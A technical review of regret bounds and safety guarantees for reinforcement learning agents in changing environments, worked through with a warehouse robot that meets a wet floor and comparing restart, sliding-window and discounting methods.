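# Guarantees for reinforcement learning agents in changing environments: what is proved, what is missing, and what this means for safety-critical use

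## What does it mean for a learning agent to adapt, and what would a guarantee promise?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Applications include robotics, driving, inventory control, advertising auctions and healthcare. Most of the theory assumes that the environment stays the same, so that an action has the same chances of each outcome tomorrow as it has today. This assumption tends to fail eventually in deployment, because machines wear, weather changes and people change their habits. An environment whose behaviour or rewards change over time is called non-stationary, and an agent working in one has to keep learning or cope in some other way. A guarantee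 for such an agent is a theorem that some measure of loss or harm stays below a stated limit if certain assumptions hold.

### A robot on a wet floor

A warehouse robot carries crates from the shelves to a packing station, and each trip is an episode. On a dry floor, the robot stops from full speed within one metre. Then a pipe leaks, and on the wet floor the robot needs two metres. At every step, the robot's state is its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, and its possible actions are to accelerate, coast or brake. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

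The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and dynamics. The dynamics are the transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Suppose the robot is moving at full speed and brakes 1.5 metres from a pallet. It hits the pallet with probability 0.01 on the dry floor and 0.91 on the wet floor. The penalty for a collision is the same on both floors, and only the dynamics have changed.

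Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents the MDP as a simplification in which the agent's observation reveals the whole state of the environment. So whether an environment counts as non-stationary depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. If the robot has a sensor that measures grip and the state includes its reading, the leak moves the robot into a different part of the same MDP without changing the dynamics. The theory of non-stationary environments deals with changes that the state leaves out.

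### How environments change

A leak that floods an aisle overnight is an abrupt change. An environment that stays constant between a limited number of such changes is piecewise stationary. Tyres that wear a little every day produce drift, and a loading dock that gets wet whenever it rains produces recurring conditions. The form of change determines what the agent should do with its old data. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, match each form to a different use of memory: the agent should quickly discount what it learned before an abrupt change, weight recent evidence more heavily under drift, and keep old records to retrieve when conditions recur. For example, a robot that forgets everything older than a day can cope with worn tyres, but it has to relearn how to handle the wet dock each time it rains.

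Whether the agent is told about a change also matters. If the warehouse sends the robot a wet-floor signal, good performance mostly shows that the robot uses the signal. Without a signal, the robot has to discover the leak by braking, and it may fail to stop properly on the attempt that reveals the wet floor.

Changes differ in cause as well as in form. Some are natural, such as leaks and wear. Other agents cause some too, as when forklift drivers start to cut corners. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) lists shifting traffic, the behaviour of interacting agents and deteriorating sensor conditions among the causes in real deployments. An adversary chooses changes to do damage, for instance by wetting the floor when the robot is fastest and most heavily loaded. The agent can also change its own surroundings, since people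 who learn that the robot always stops may begin to step in front of it. Theorems often exclude changes caused by the agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020), for example, assumes that rewards and dynamics vary independently of the agent's policy.

### Adapting, generalising and being robust

The robot adapts if it learns after the change, revising its estimate of the dynamics after a few long stops and starting to brake earlier. It generalises if its training already covered wet floors well enough for its behaviour to work on this one. It is robust if it follows one fixed policy that works tolerably in both conditions, such as never exceeding half speed, even though this slows its deliveries on dry days.

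Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. Run and Ding point out that a model can do well on new tasks that each stay constant and still fail when a task changes halfway through. For example, a robot that practised only on simulated floors that were entirely dry or entirely wet may settle on "dry" in its first minute and never reconsider. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark covering 17 robust learning algorithms, starts from the observation that robustness to one kind of shift need not extend to other kinds or to combinations. A policy that tolerates a wet floor may fail when the camera fogs up at the same time.

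In-context reinforcement learning, the subject of Run and Ding's survey, has features of both adapting and generalising. The network's weights stay fixed after training, and the agent changes its behaviour by reading a record of its recent experience. It learned to do this in training, but it responds to evidence that arrives only after the environment changes, so it counts as adapting under the definition above.

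### Measuring the loss

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses in comparison with some better-informed alternative. Write $V_t(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in round $t$, and $\pi_t$ for the policy that the agent actually follows in that round. Over $T$ rounds,

$$\text{static regret} = \max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t(\pi)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t(\pi_t), \qquad \text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{\pi} V_t(\pi)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t(\pi_t).$$

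Static regret compares the agent with the single policy that is best over the whole run, while dynamic regret compares it with the best policy at each moment. The formulas differ only in whether the maximum is taken outside or inside the sum. Taking it inside can only raise the benchmark, so dynamic regret is always at least as large as static regret, as *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) notes.

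The gap can be large. Each delivery is one round, and the robot has two policies. Driving fast earns a reward of 1.0 per delivery on the dry floor and 0.2 on the wet one. Driving slowly earns 0.6 on either. The floor is dry for 700 deliveries and wet for the next 300.

| Behaviour | Dry (700) | Wet (300) | Total | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 700 | 60 | 760 | 0 | 120 |
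| Always slow | 420 | 180 | 600 | 160 | 280 |
| Fast, then slow after 50 wet deliveries | 700 | 160 | 860 | −100 | 20 |

The robot that never slows down has zero static regret, because "always fast" is the best single policy for the whole run. But after the leak, it loses two thirds of the available reward on every delivery. Its dynamic regret includes this loss, which is 0.4 per delivery for 300 deliveries, or 120 in total. The robot that learns late has negative static regret, because it earns more than any fixed policy.

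*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives a mathematical version in which the agent picks a number $x$ in each of $T$ rounds. Its loss per round is $x^2$ in the first half of the run and $x^2-2x$ in the second, so the best choice is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed choice, $x=1/2$, has a total loss $T/4$ higher than switching from 0 to 1. An algorithm can therefore match the static benchmark, which is the best fixed choice, and still lose an average of $1/4$ more per round than it would by switching, however long the run.

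High dynamic regret can mean a poor agent or an unlearnable environment. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023), which studies problems with actions and rewards but no states, shows that even an optimal agent can have dynamic regret that grows in proportion to the length of the run when the problem is nearly stationary. The benchmark may be too demanding. If puddles appear and dry within a single delivery, the comparator avoids every one, but the robot has nothing to learn from.

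Any limit on dynamic regret has to depend on how much the environment changes, and the literature measures this in two main ways. The number of changes, $L$, counts the moments at which rewards or dynamics differ from the moment before. The variation budget, $\Delta$, adds up the sizes of the changes. In the version that Cheung and colleagues use, with rewards $r_t$ and transition probabilities $p_t$ at step $t$, the reward part and the dynamics part together come to

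$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{s,a}\,|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)|+\max_{s,a}\,\lVert p_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-p_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1\Big).$$

The second term finds the state and action whose outcome probabilities change most and adds up the sizes of those changes over all next states. When the pipe leaks, the chance of a collision rises by 0.90 and the chance of a safe stop falls by 0.90, for a total of 1.8. If no other state and action changes more, the leak has $L=1$ and $\Delta=1.8$. If the floor instead gets wet evenly over 300 steps, $L$ becomes 300 while $\Delta$ stays at 1.8. If it floods and dries out ten times, $L=20$ and $\Delta=36$, even though the robot has met only two conditions, because both measures count each return to an earlier condition as another change.

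Other measures of change suit other problems. For learners that face repeated episodes, *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sums only the differences between one episode and the next, so a wet patch at the same point of every trip adds nothing to the total. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) counts only how often the best action changes. A floor that goes from damp to soaked and back changes a great deal by the first two measures but not at all by this one, provided driving slowly remains best throughout.

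Theorists usually aim for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. Besbes and colleagues proved, for a setting without states, that no policy can guarantee this if the variation budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because every policy's worst-case dynamic regret then grows in proportion too.

### Four kinds of promise

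The literature contains four kinds of guarantee: low regret, a generalisation bound, stability, and constraint satisfaction. Each limits a different quantity, and none alone guarantees that a robot will not hit someone.

A regret bound limits a total, which can come from many slow deliveries or from a few disastrous ones. Run and Ding warn that two agents with similar average return can behave very differently: one may recover immediately after each shift, while the other fails catastrophically and makes up for it between shifts. The scale of the rewards is another difficulty, because Cheung and colleagues, like many theorists, place expected rewards between 0 and 1. A collision can then count as no worse in that step than any other step without reward. An engineer who considers a collision as bad as losing a thousand deliveries has to fit both on that scale, and the bound, converted back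 into deliveries, grows roughly a thousandfold.

A generalisation bound limits how much worse an agent does in new environments than in its training environments. Such bounds typically concern an average over environments that resemble the training set, so an agent can do well on average and still fail disastrously in one environment. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients across three types of the disease and three age groups. Policies that had met their safety limits in training often broke them on new patients. This shows that safety in training is poor evidence of safety elsewhere, although the experiment used only one simulator and doesn't refute any theorem.

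Stability comes from control theory and means, roughly, that the system's deviation from its target stays bounded, or shrinks back after a disturbance. The bound can be too wide to help. A proof that the robot never overshoots by more than two metres establishes stability, but the robot could still hit a person standing one metre away. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) includes a test in which the dynamics switch abruptly at step 300. The response stayed bounded, as the theory predicts, but tracking deteriorated right after the switch, while the controller's model still described the old dynamics. Control theory can also certify that a system never enters a forbidden region, but *Learning When to Stop* (2026) observes that classical methods of this kind need an accurate model of the dynamics. An unnoticed leak makes the model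 inaccurate.

Constraint satisfaction addresses harm most directly. The designer adds a separate cost signal, such as one unit per near-miss, and requires its expected total to stay below a limit, which turns the MDP into a constrained MDP. If the limit is ten near-misses per thousand deliveries, the robot can meet it with none in the 700 dry deliveries and ten in the first hour after the leak. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that limits on a cumulative cost do not directly prevent unsafe individual decisions. Such clustering is likely because the agent keeps acting on its old knowledge until it has learned better, and Tomashevskiy describes the resulting bursts of unsafe behaviour. Both he and *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) add that designers of safe-learning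 methods have mostly assumed fixed or, at best, slowly varying environments. A limit at every step would come closest to what a safety engineer wants, but it too holds only under some model of the dynamics and usually only with some probability.

### Four questions to put to any guarantee

A guarantee holds only under its assumptions. Cheung and colleagues assume that, under the environment's current dynamics, the agent can always get from any state to any other in finite expected time. A robot that a worker can reset after a collision satisfies this. A wrecked robot or an injured person does not, so the assumption excludes irreversible harm from the analysis. The data can also limit a guarantee. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) certify a region of policy parameters as safe and force every later update to stay inside it, but the certificate covers only the distribution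 of the demonstration data. If all the demonstrations took place on a dry floor, the certificate does not extend to the leak. What happens when an assumption fails is largely an open question. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists algorithms that adapt, or at least degrade gracefully, under wrong assumptions about the environment among the remaining challenges.

The meaning of a guarantee depends on what it bounds and over what period. A limit on total loss for a year allows all of the loss to occur in one afternoon. Run and Ding recommend also reporting recovery time, which is how long the agent takes after a shift to regain a set fraction of the best possible performance. The late learner in the table needs 50 deliveries to recover, which a reader could not work out from its dynamic regret of 20.

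Guarantees also differ in how they account for chance. Cheung and colleagues bound expected regret, which is an average over all possible random outcomes. A robot that loses nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and loses 1,000 in the remaining one has an expected regret of 10. Other theorems hold "with high probability". If that means 95 per cent for each robot, about ten robots in a fleet of 200 may exceed the bound, and the theorem places no limit on their regret.

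With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent cannot lose more than $T$ in $T$ steps, so a bound is informative only if the run is long enough to bring it below $T$. A result by Cheung and colleagues, which involves no learning algorithm, shows how long that can take. Their comparator earns, at each step, the best long-run average reward available if the environment stayed as it is at that step. They prove that no policy can beat this comparator by more than $4(D+1)\sqrt{(B_r+2DB_p)\,T}$, where $B_r$ and $B_p$ are the reward and dynamics parts of the variation budget and $D$ is the longest expected time, in steps, that the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest policy. If the robot decides ten times a second and a worker takes a minute to reset it after a collision, $D$ is at least 600. With $D=600$, $B_r=0$ and the single leak's $B_p=1.8$, the bound exceeds $T$, and so rules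 out nothing, until about 12.5 billion steps have passed, which is some forty years of uninterrupted work. The true gap may be far smaller, since the formula covers the worst case.

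## How well can an agent track change when it is told how much to expect?

An agent in a changing environment has to stop relying on old data eventually. If it forgets too fast, it has to relearn things that are still true, and if it forgets too slowly, it acts on conditions that have passed. This is simplest to analyse when the agent is told the variation budget $\Delta$ in advance and can use it to choose how long its memory should be. Theorists have bounded how much reward such an agent can lose, and have proved that no algorithm can lose much less in the worst case.

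### Three ways to forget

*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes restarts, sliding windows and discounting. An agent that restarts throws away all its data every $W$ rounds. An agent with a sliding window uses only data from the last $W$ rounds. An agent that discounts keeps all its data, but in every round it multiplies the weight of each old observation by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

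Suppose the warehouse robot predicts its stopping distance by averaging past stops, and has made 1,000 dry stops of one metre each when the pipe leaks and the distance rises to two metres. After 100 wet stops, the average over its whole history is only 1.09 metres. With a window of 100 stops, the average is 2 metres. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is about 1.63 metres, because the wet stops carry 63% of the weight. With a restart every 100 stops, the estimate depends on when the leak starts. If it starts 50 stops after a restart, the average reaches 1.5 metres after 50 wet stops, and then the next restart erases the data, leaving the robot with no estimate.

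The discounting weights add up to about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here, so discounting acts much like a window of that length. It needs less storage than a window because the agent can update running totals and discard the raw data. Wang and colleagues say that discounting often works better in practice when the environment drifts gradually.

### How long should the memory be?

Restarts are the easiest of the three to analyse. After $n$ rounds in an unchanging environment, an agent's estimates are typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Over $W$ rounds, these errors add up to a loss of about $\sqrt{W}$. An agent that restarts every $W$ rounds goes through $T/W$ such periods in $T$ rounds, so its total loss from relearning is about $(T/W)\sqrt{W}=T/\sqrt{W}$.

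Stale data cost something too. If the environment changes by $\Delta_i$ during period $i$, the agent's estimates can be wrong by about $\Delta_i$ in each of the $W$ rounds, for a loss of $W\Delta_i$. Over all periods this comes to $W\Delta$. With constants set to one,

$$\text{loss}(W)\approx\frac{T}{\sqrt{W}}+W\Delta .$$

A longer memory reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest at $W=(T/2\Delta)^{2/3}$, where the loss is about $1.9\,\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

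For a run of $T=1{,}000{,}000$ rounds with $\Delta=10$, the best restart interval is about 1,360 rounds. The agent then loses about 27,100 in reward to relearning and about 13,600 to stale data, for a total of about 4% of the largest possible reward. With $\Delta=10{,}000$, the best interval shrinks to about 14 rounds and the loss rises to about 41%.

The loss per round is $1.9\,(\Delta/T)^{1/3}$, so it depends only on the average change per round, $\Delta/T$. Halving the loss per round requires cutting the rate of change to an eighth. If the environment keeps changing by 0.01 per round, the agent loses about 41% of the reward whether the run lasts a million rounds or a billion, so its total loss is linear in $T$. Tyre wear alone cannot sustain that rate indefinitely, because it moves each probability in one direction and probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Only conditions that keep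 moving back and forth can sustain it, such as a floor that gets wet and dries all year round.

The cube root also gives a poor guarantee in environments that change rarely but sharply. If there are $L$ abrupt changes and the agent restarts exactly when each one happens, it faces about $L$ stationary problems of $T/L$ rounds, loses $\sqrt{T/L}$ on each, and loses $\sqrt{LT}$ overall. For ten changes in a million rounds, that is about 0.3% of the reward. An agent that restarts on a fixed schedule does worse, because each change can spoil up to $W$ rounds. Its loss is $T/\sqrt{W}+LW$, the same formula as before with $L$ in place of $\Delta$, which again gives 4% for ten changes. So to get $\sqrt{LT}$ from restarts, the agent has to know when the changes happen, or detect them. According to Wang and colleagues, MASTER, an algorithm that restarts when its tests detect a change, achieves the smaller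 of $\sqrt{LT}$ and $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithms and factors for the size of the problem.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

The proof divides the run into blocks of $N$ rounds. In each block, one of two actions, chosen by a coin toss at the start, is better by $1/\sqrt{N}$. An agent needs about $1/g^2$ noisy observations to detect a difference of size $g$, so it needs about $N$ rounds to find the better action, and by then the block is over. Any agent therefore picks the worse action for a sizeable share of the block and loses about $\sqrt{N}$. Over $T/N$ blocks, it loses about $T/\sqrt{N}$.

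The changes between blocks must fit within the variation budget. Each is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the $T/N$ changes add up to about $T/N^{3/2}$. Setting this equal to $\Delta$ gives $N=(T/\Delta)^{2/3}$ and a loss of $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the same order as the loss from restarts. For a million rounds and $\Delta=10$, there are about 464 blocks of 2,154 rounds, and the actions differ by about 0.02. With constants again set to one, every agent loses at least 2.2%, against 4% for the agent with periodic restarts. If there are $L$ blocks and no limit on the size of the changes, the same argument gives a loss of $\sqrt{LT}$.

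*Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) and *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extend this argument to MDPs. Mao and colleagues needed to change only the dynamics between blocks, not the rewards. *Optimistic Policy Optimization is Provably Efficient in Non-stationary MDPs* (2021) contains a similar proof and concludes that an MDP whose variation budget grows in proportion to $T$ is unlearnable.

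This lower bound, like the result by Besbes and colleagues for problems without states, concerns the worst case, and an agent can do better in some environments with such a budget. Mao and colleagues design each new block so that nothing learned in earlier blocks helps. At the loading dock, old wet-floor data become useful again whenever it rains, so the bound does not show that a robot that keeps them must do badly.

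In the block argument, noise makes the better action harder to identify, so less noise should help. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, works out how much it helps in bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. Given budgets for both the variance of the rewards and their variation over time, Zhang determines the lowest achievable worst-case dynamic regret to within a logarithmic factor. Lower variance lets the agent estimate rewards from fewer samples, but the agent still has to check the actions it is not using, since they may have improved. For example, unless it has another way to sense that the floor is dry, a robot that slowed down after a leak has to drive fast again to learn whether its braking has returned to normal, which is dangerous if the floor is still wet.

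### What states add

In a bandit, the agent can try any action in any round, but in an MDP its actions also determine which state comes next, and therefore which data it can collect. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) explain in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of their 2020 paper, that this is why the diameter $D$, the longest expected travel time between two states, matters so much. The robot can't learn how it brakes at full speed near a pallet until it reaches that state, and the harder such states are to reach, the more it loses while learning.

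If the robot misjudges one braking step, it also misjudges the value of every earlier step that leads there. Zhou and colleagues argue that planning over long episodes therefore makes agents more sensitive to drift. In their analysis, an agent that ignores the drift can suffer linear regret once the variation budget reaches the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.001 for a million steps. In linear bandits, the same happens only once the budget reaches a constant size. But their figure comes from an upper bound, so it marks the point where their guarantee stops being informative, and an actual agent may cope with much more drift.

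Most algorithms in this area rely on optimism, which raises a further difficulty. An optimistic agent keeps a confidence set of all the environment models compatible with its data. It picks the model with the highest achievable reward and follows the best policy for that model. Either the policy earns the expected reward, or the agent collects data that rule the model out. In a stationary environment, the confidence set contains the true model with high probability, and the proofs use this to bound the loss in terms of the true diameter.

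An agent that uses a sliding window averages data from different dynamics, and the average can be unlike any dynamics that ever existed. Cheung and colleagues show this with a counterexample that has two states and two actions in each. The states can be pictured as two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. At any time, buttons of one colour take the agent to the other room, and buttons of the other colour do nothing. The agent can therefore always change rooms in one step, so the true diameter is always 1.

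Take a window of 400 steps. Blue works during steps 1–100 and 201–300, and red works during steps 101–200 and 301–400. In the first half, the agent presses red in the left room and blue in the right room. In the second half, it presses blue in the left room and red in the right room. It starts on the left and presses the dead red button 100 times. At step 101 red starts to work, and the agent moves to the right room. There it presses blue, which has just stopped working, until step 200. It then switches to red, just as red stops working, and stays put for another 100 steps. At step 301 red works again and takes it back to the left room, where it presses the dead blue button until the end. It has collected these data:

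| Room and button | Presses | Changes of room | Estimated chance of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, red | 101 | 1 | 1/101 |
| Left, blue | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, red | 101 | 1 | 1/101 |
| Right, blue | 99 | 0 | 0 |

According to these estimates, changing rooms takes 101 steps on average. With a window of 800 steps and phases twice as long, it would take 201, so the estimated diameter grows in proportion to the window. Yet the dynamics changed only three times, and the variation budget is 6 whatever the window's length.

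The usual confidence set does not solve the problem, because it allows only for chance errors in the estimates, and this allowance shrinks as data accumulate. Cheung and colleagues give a counterexample and prove that every model in its confidence set has a diameter of at least order $\sqrt{W/\log W}$, which grows without bound with the window length $W$. The counterexample depends on an unlucky sequence of actions. It shows that the estimated diameter cannot be bounded by the true one in general, so the standard proof fails. It does not prove that an optimistic agent with a sliding window would lose a lot of reward.

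Their remedy is to widen the confidence set so that the agent also accepts models whose transition probabilities differ from its estimates by up to an extra $\eta$, summed over next states. With $\eta=0.1$ in the example, the wider set includes a model in which a button works at least one time in 20, so changing rooms takes at most 20 steps on average, however long the window is.

The proof then separates two cases. If the widened set contains the current dynamics, the set includes a model with a small diameter, and the usual argument works. If it does not, the dynamics must have changed by more than about $\eta$ within the window. The variation budget allows this only about $\Delta/\eta$ times, and each time spoils about $W$ steps, for a loss of $W\Delta/\eta$. Widening also has a running cost, because the agent may act on a model that is wrong by $\eta$ at every step, which adds up to $T\eta$.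 Leaving out the size of the problem and the smaller terms, the total is

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{W}}+\frac{W\Delta}{\eta}+T\eta .$$

The best choice of $W$ and $\eta$ gives a loss of order $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, worse than the $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for bandits. For a million steps with $\Delta=10$ and constants set to one, it is about 16% of the reward instead of 4%. The full bound that Cheung and colleagues prove for their algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, is of order

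$$D\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}(\Delta+1)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. When there is only one state, the agent has no dynamics to learn, and the same algorithm attains the bandit rate.

The factors in front matter a lot. Suppose the robot has three actions and distinguishes ten speeds and ten distances, giving 100 states. With the diameter of 600 steps and the single leak of size 1.8 from the earlier example, and even with the constant set to one, the bound exceeds $T$ for about the first $7\times10^{17}$ steps, or about two billion years at ten decisions a second. The robot would surely learn to brake earlier long before that, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

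Cheung and colleagues show that the ordinary confidence set is enough, without widening, if for every pair of states some action leads from one to the other with a probability that stays above a fixed minimum throughout the run. Controlling the stock of a single product meets this condition under a mild assumption about demand. The two rooms do not meet it, because each button stops working at times, and neither does the robot, because no single action takes it from full speed to a standstill ten metres away.

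### Restarted Q-learning

Another way to avoid the problem is to use Q-learning, which doesn't estimate the dynamics, so there is no estimated model whose diameter could grow. The agent instead keeps a table with one number for each state and action, estimating the total reward it can still collect if it takes that action in that state. It updates these numbers directly from experience.

Mao and colleagues combine Q-learning with periodic restarts in an algorithm called RestartQ-UCB, which assumes that the run consists of episodes of $H$ steps. At each restart, the agent resets every value estimate in its table to the largest possible value, so that every action looks worth trying. As data come in, it lowers the estimates but adds a bonus for uncertainty. An earlier version also added a bonus for drift, which required the agent to know how much the environment would change in each period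 between restarts. Mao and colleagues then noticed that this bonus is the same for all actions, so leaving it out does not change which action looks best. Without it, the estimates become slightly too low and the errors accumulate over an episode, but the order of the bound stays the same. The agent still needs to know the total budget to set the number of restarts.

The result is an upper bound of order $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}H\,T^{2/3}$. The block argument gives a lower bound of order $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}$, which is smaller by a factor of $H^{1/3}$, or about 8 for episodes of 600 steps. Mao and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound can be raised.

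Part of the improvement over $T^{3/4}$ comes from the setting. Each episode ends after $H$ steps and a new one begins, so the agent cannot get stuck in a remote state for long. Cheung and colleagues study one continuous run without resets. For that setting, Mao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}D^{2/3}T^{2/3}$. They also list an algorithm for it by Ortner and colleagues (2019) that attains $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ but must know the variation within each interval in advance. So nobody has proved that $T^{3/4}$ is unavoidable without resets, though the algorithm with widening does no better.

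The bound for restarted Q-learning is also far smaller for the robot, but still large. One-minute trips at ten decisions a second give $H=600$. The variation budget in this setting adds up the changes at every step of the episode, so the leak counts 600 times and $\Delta=1{,}080$. With the constant set to one, the bound drops below $T$ after about 220,000 years. By the same arithmetic, an algorithm that matched the lower bound would need about 370 years. States and actions contribute only a factor of 300 to these figures, and the length of the episode contributes most of the rest. If the robot made one decision a second, the 220,000 years would fall to about 220.

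Simulation results are more favourable. Mao and colleagues tested their algorithm on a combination-lock task, where the agent must find a long sequence of correct actions, and averaged the results over 30 runs. With abrupt changes, it collected 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts. It also matched a more elaborate method by Zhou and colleagues while using 0.18% of the computing time. These results are evidence that restarts help at run lengths where the bounds are uninformative, although they come from one artificial task.

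### Linear models and larger function classes

A finer grid of speeds and distances would give the robot thousands of states, and the bounds so far assume that the states are unrelated. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has $d$ known features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features with unknown coefficients. The robot can then use a stop from one distance to learn about stops from other distances. The environment changes when the coefficients change, but the same features must be adequate for both dry and wet floors.

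Zhou and colleagues analyse restarts in this setting and prove a smaller bound on the loss when the agent knows more about how much the environment changes. If it knows the amount of change within each period between restarts, it can add an allowance for that change to its estimates, and the bound is of order $d^{4/3}H^{4/3}\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If it knows only the total, the term for stale data in the proof rises from $W\Delta$ to $W^{3/2}\Delta$. Balancing that term against $T/\sqrt{W}$ gives a shorter memory, of order $\sqrt{T/\Delta}$, and a bound of order $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. In the example with a million rounds and $\Delta=10$, the bound grows from about 4% to about 10%, with constants set to one.

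Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, obtained the same $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ rate with discounting. They also found a mistake in a 2019 analysis of linear bandits by Cheung and colleagues, which had claimed the better rate of $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for sliding windows. Three later papers on discounting, restarts and randomised exploration had reused the argument. One step required a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, and Touati and Vincent gave counterexamples. Their repair multiplies the stale-data term in the bound by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{W}$, which again leads to $W^{3/2}\Delta$ and to the exponent 3/4.

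Wang and colleagues have since simplified the proof for discounting and improved its dependence on $d$, but the exponent remains 3/4, while the lower bound for linear bandits has the exponent 2/3. MASTER closes this gap when the set of available actions stays fixed, but it is an open question whether any algorithm can close it when the set changes from round to round. Wang and colleagues also extend discounting to two further classes of MDP. In linear mixture MDPs, the dynamics are a weighted mixture of known models. In multinomial logit mixture MDPs, a formula that always yields valid probabilities replaces the linear one, and they give the first dynamic regret bound for this class.

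Zhou and colleagues tested linear methods on a problem with 15 states, 7 actions and 20,000 steps, in which the environment cycled through five different MDPs. Methods that restarted clearly beat those that ignored the changes, especially when the changes were abrupt rather than gradual. But the researchers considered the worst-case analysis too pessimistic and scaled down the exploration bonus, using a factor of 0.001 in its formula, so the theorem does not cover the version of the algorithm that performed well.

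Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation*, drop the linear form. Their agent picks its value estimates from any given class of functions and uses a sliding window. The bound depends on a measure of the class's complexity, and the method is efficient as long as the variation budget is not too large. The assumptions are demanding, though. The class must contain the exact optimal values for every episode, which for the robot means those for the dry floor, the soaked floor and everything in between. It must also be closed under one step of planning with any episode's dynamics. The agent also needs to know the variation within its window, not just the total. These conditions cannot be taken for granted for neural networks, the function class of most practical interest.

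Recent work extends the same approach to other kinds of problem. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) treats continuous states and actions. It assumes that the dynamics always belong to one class of functions, defined by a kernel (a formula for how similar two situations are), and that a budget limits how much these functions change from episode to episode. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) covers actor-critic methods, in which the agent uses estimated values to adjust its policy directly. The settings of these methods depend on the variation budget. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returns to restarts in the episodic setting of Mao and colleagues.

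*Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) studies many small MDPs that run side by side, such as machines that wear down whether or not a mechanic services them. Its headline rate for each MDP is $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$, where $V$ is the variation of that MDP's dynamics. The theorem assumes that in every episode the agent has a positive chance of visiting every state and trying every action there. For a robot, this includes dangerous actions such as braking too late at full speed. The stated bound has no term for how small that chance may be. It has extra terms for estimating $V$, which are at least of order $T^{4/5}$ for any choice of the algorithm's parameters, so the headline rate applies to an agent that already knows $V$.

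The table leaves out constants and logarithms. $T$ is the number of steps, except for restless bandits, where it is the number of episodes. The definitions of $\Delta$ differ between settings, so the rows show how each loss grows, but the sizes of the losses can't be compared directly.

| Setting | Rate | Main assumptions | What the agent must know about change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite MDP, no resets (Cheung and colleagues) | $D S^{2/3}A^{1/2}(\Delta+1)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | Under the dynamics of any moment, the agent can get from every state to every other | Total budget |
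| Finite MDP, episodes (Mao and colleagues) | $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}H\,T^{2/3}$ | Fixed episode length; long run | Total budget |
| Linear MDP, restarts (Zhou and colleagues) | $d^{4/3}H^{4/3}\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Known features that stay valid | Total budget and variation in each period |
| Linear MDP, restarts (Zhou and colleagues) or discounting (Touati and Vincent) | $d^{5/4}H^{5/4}\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | Known features that stay valid | Total budget |
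| Linear mixture MDP, discounting (Wang and colleagues) | $Hd\,\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | Dynamics that mix known models | Total budget |
| Restless bandits (*Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels*) | $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$ per process | Positive chance of trying everything in every episode | Total budget of each process |
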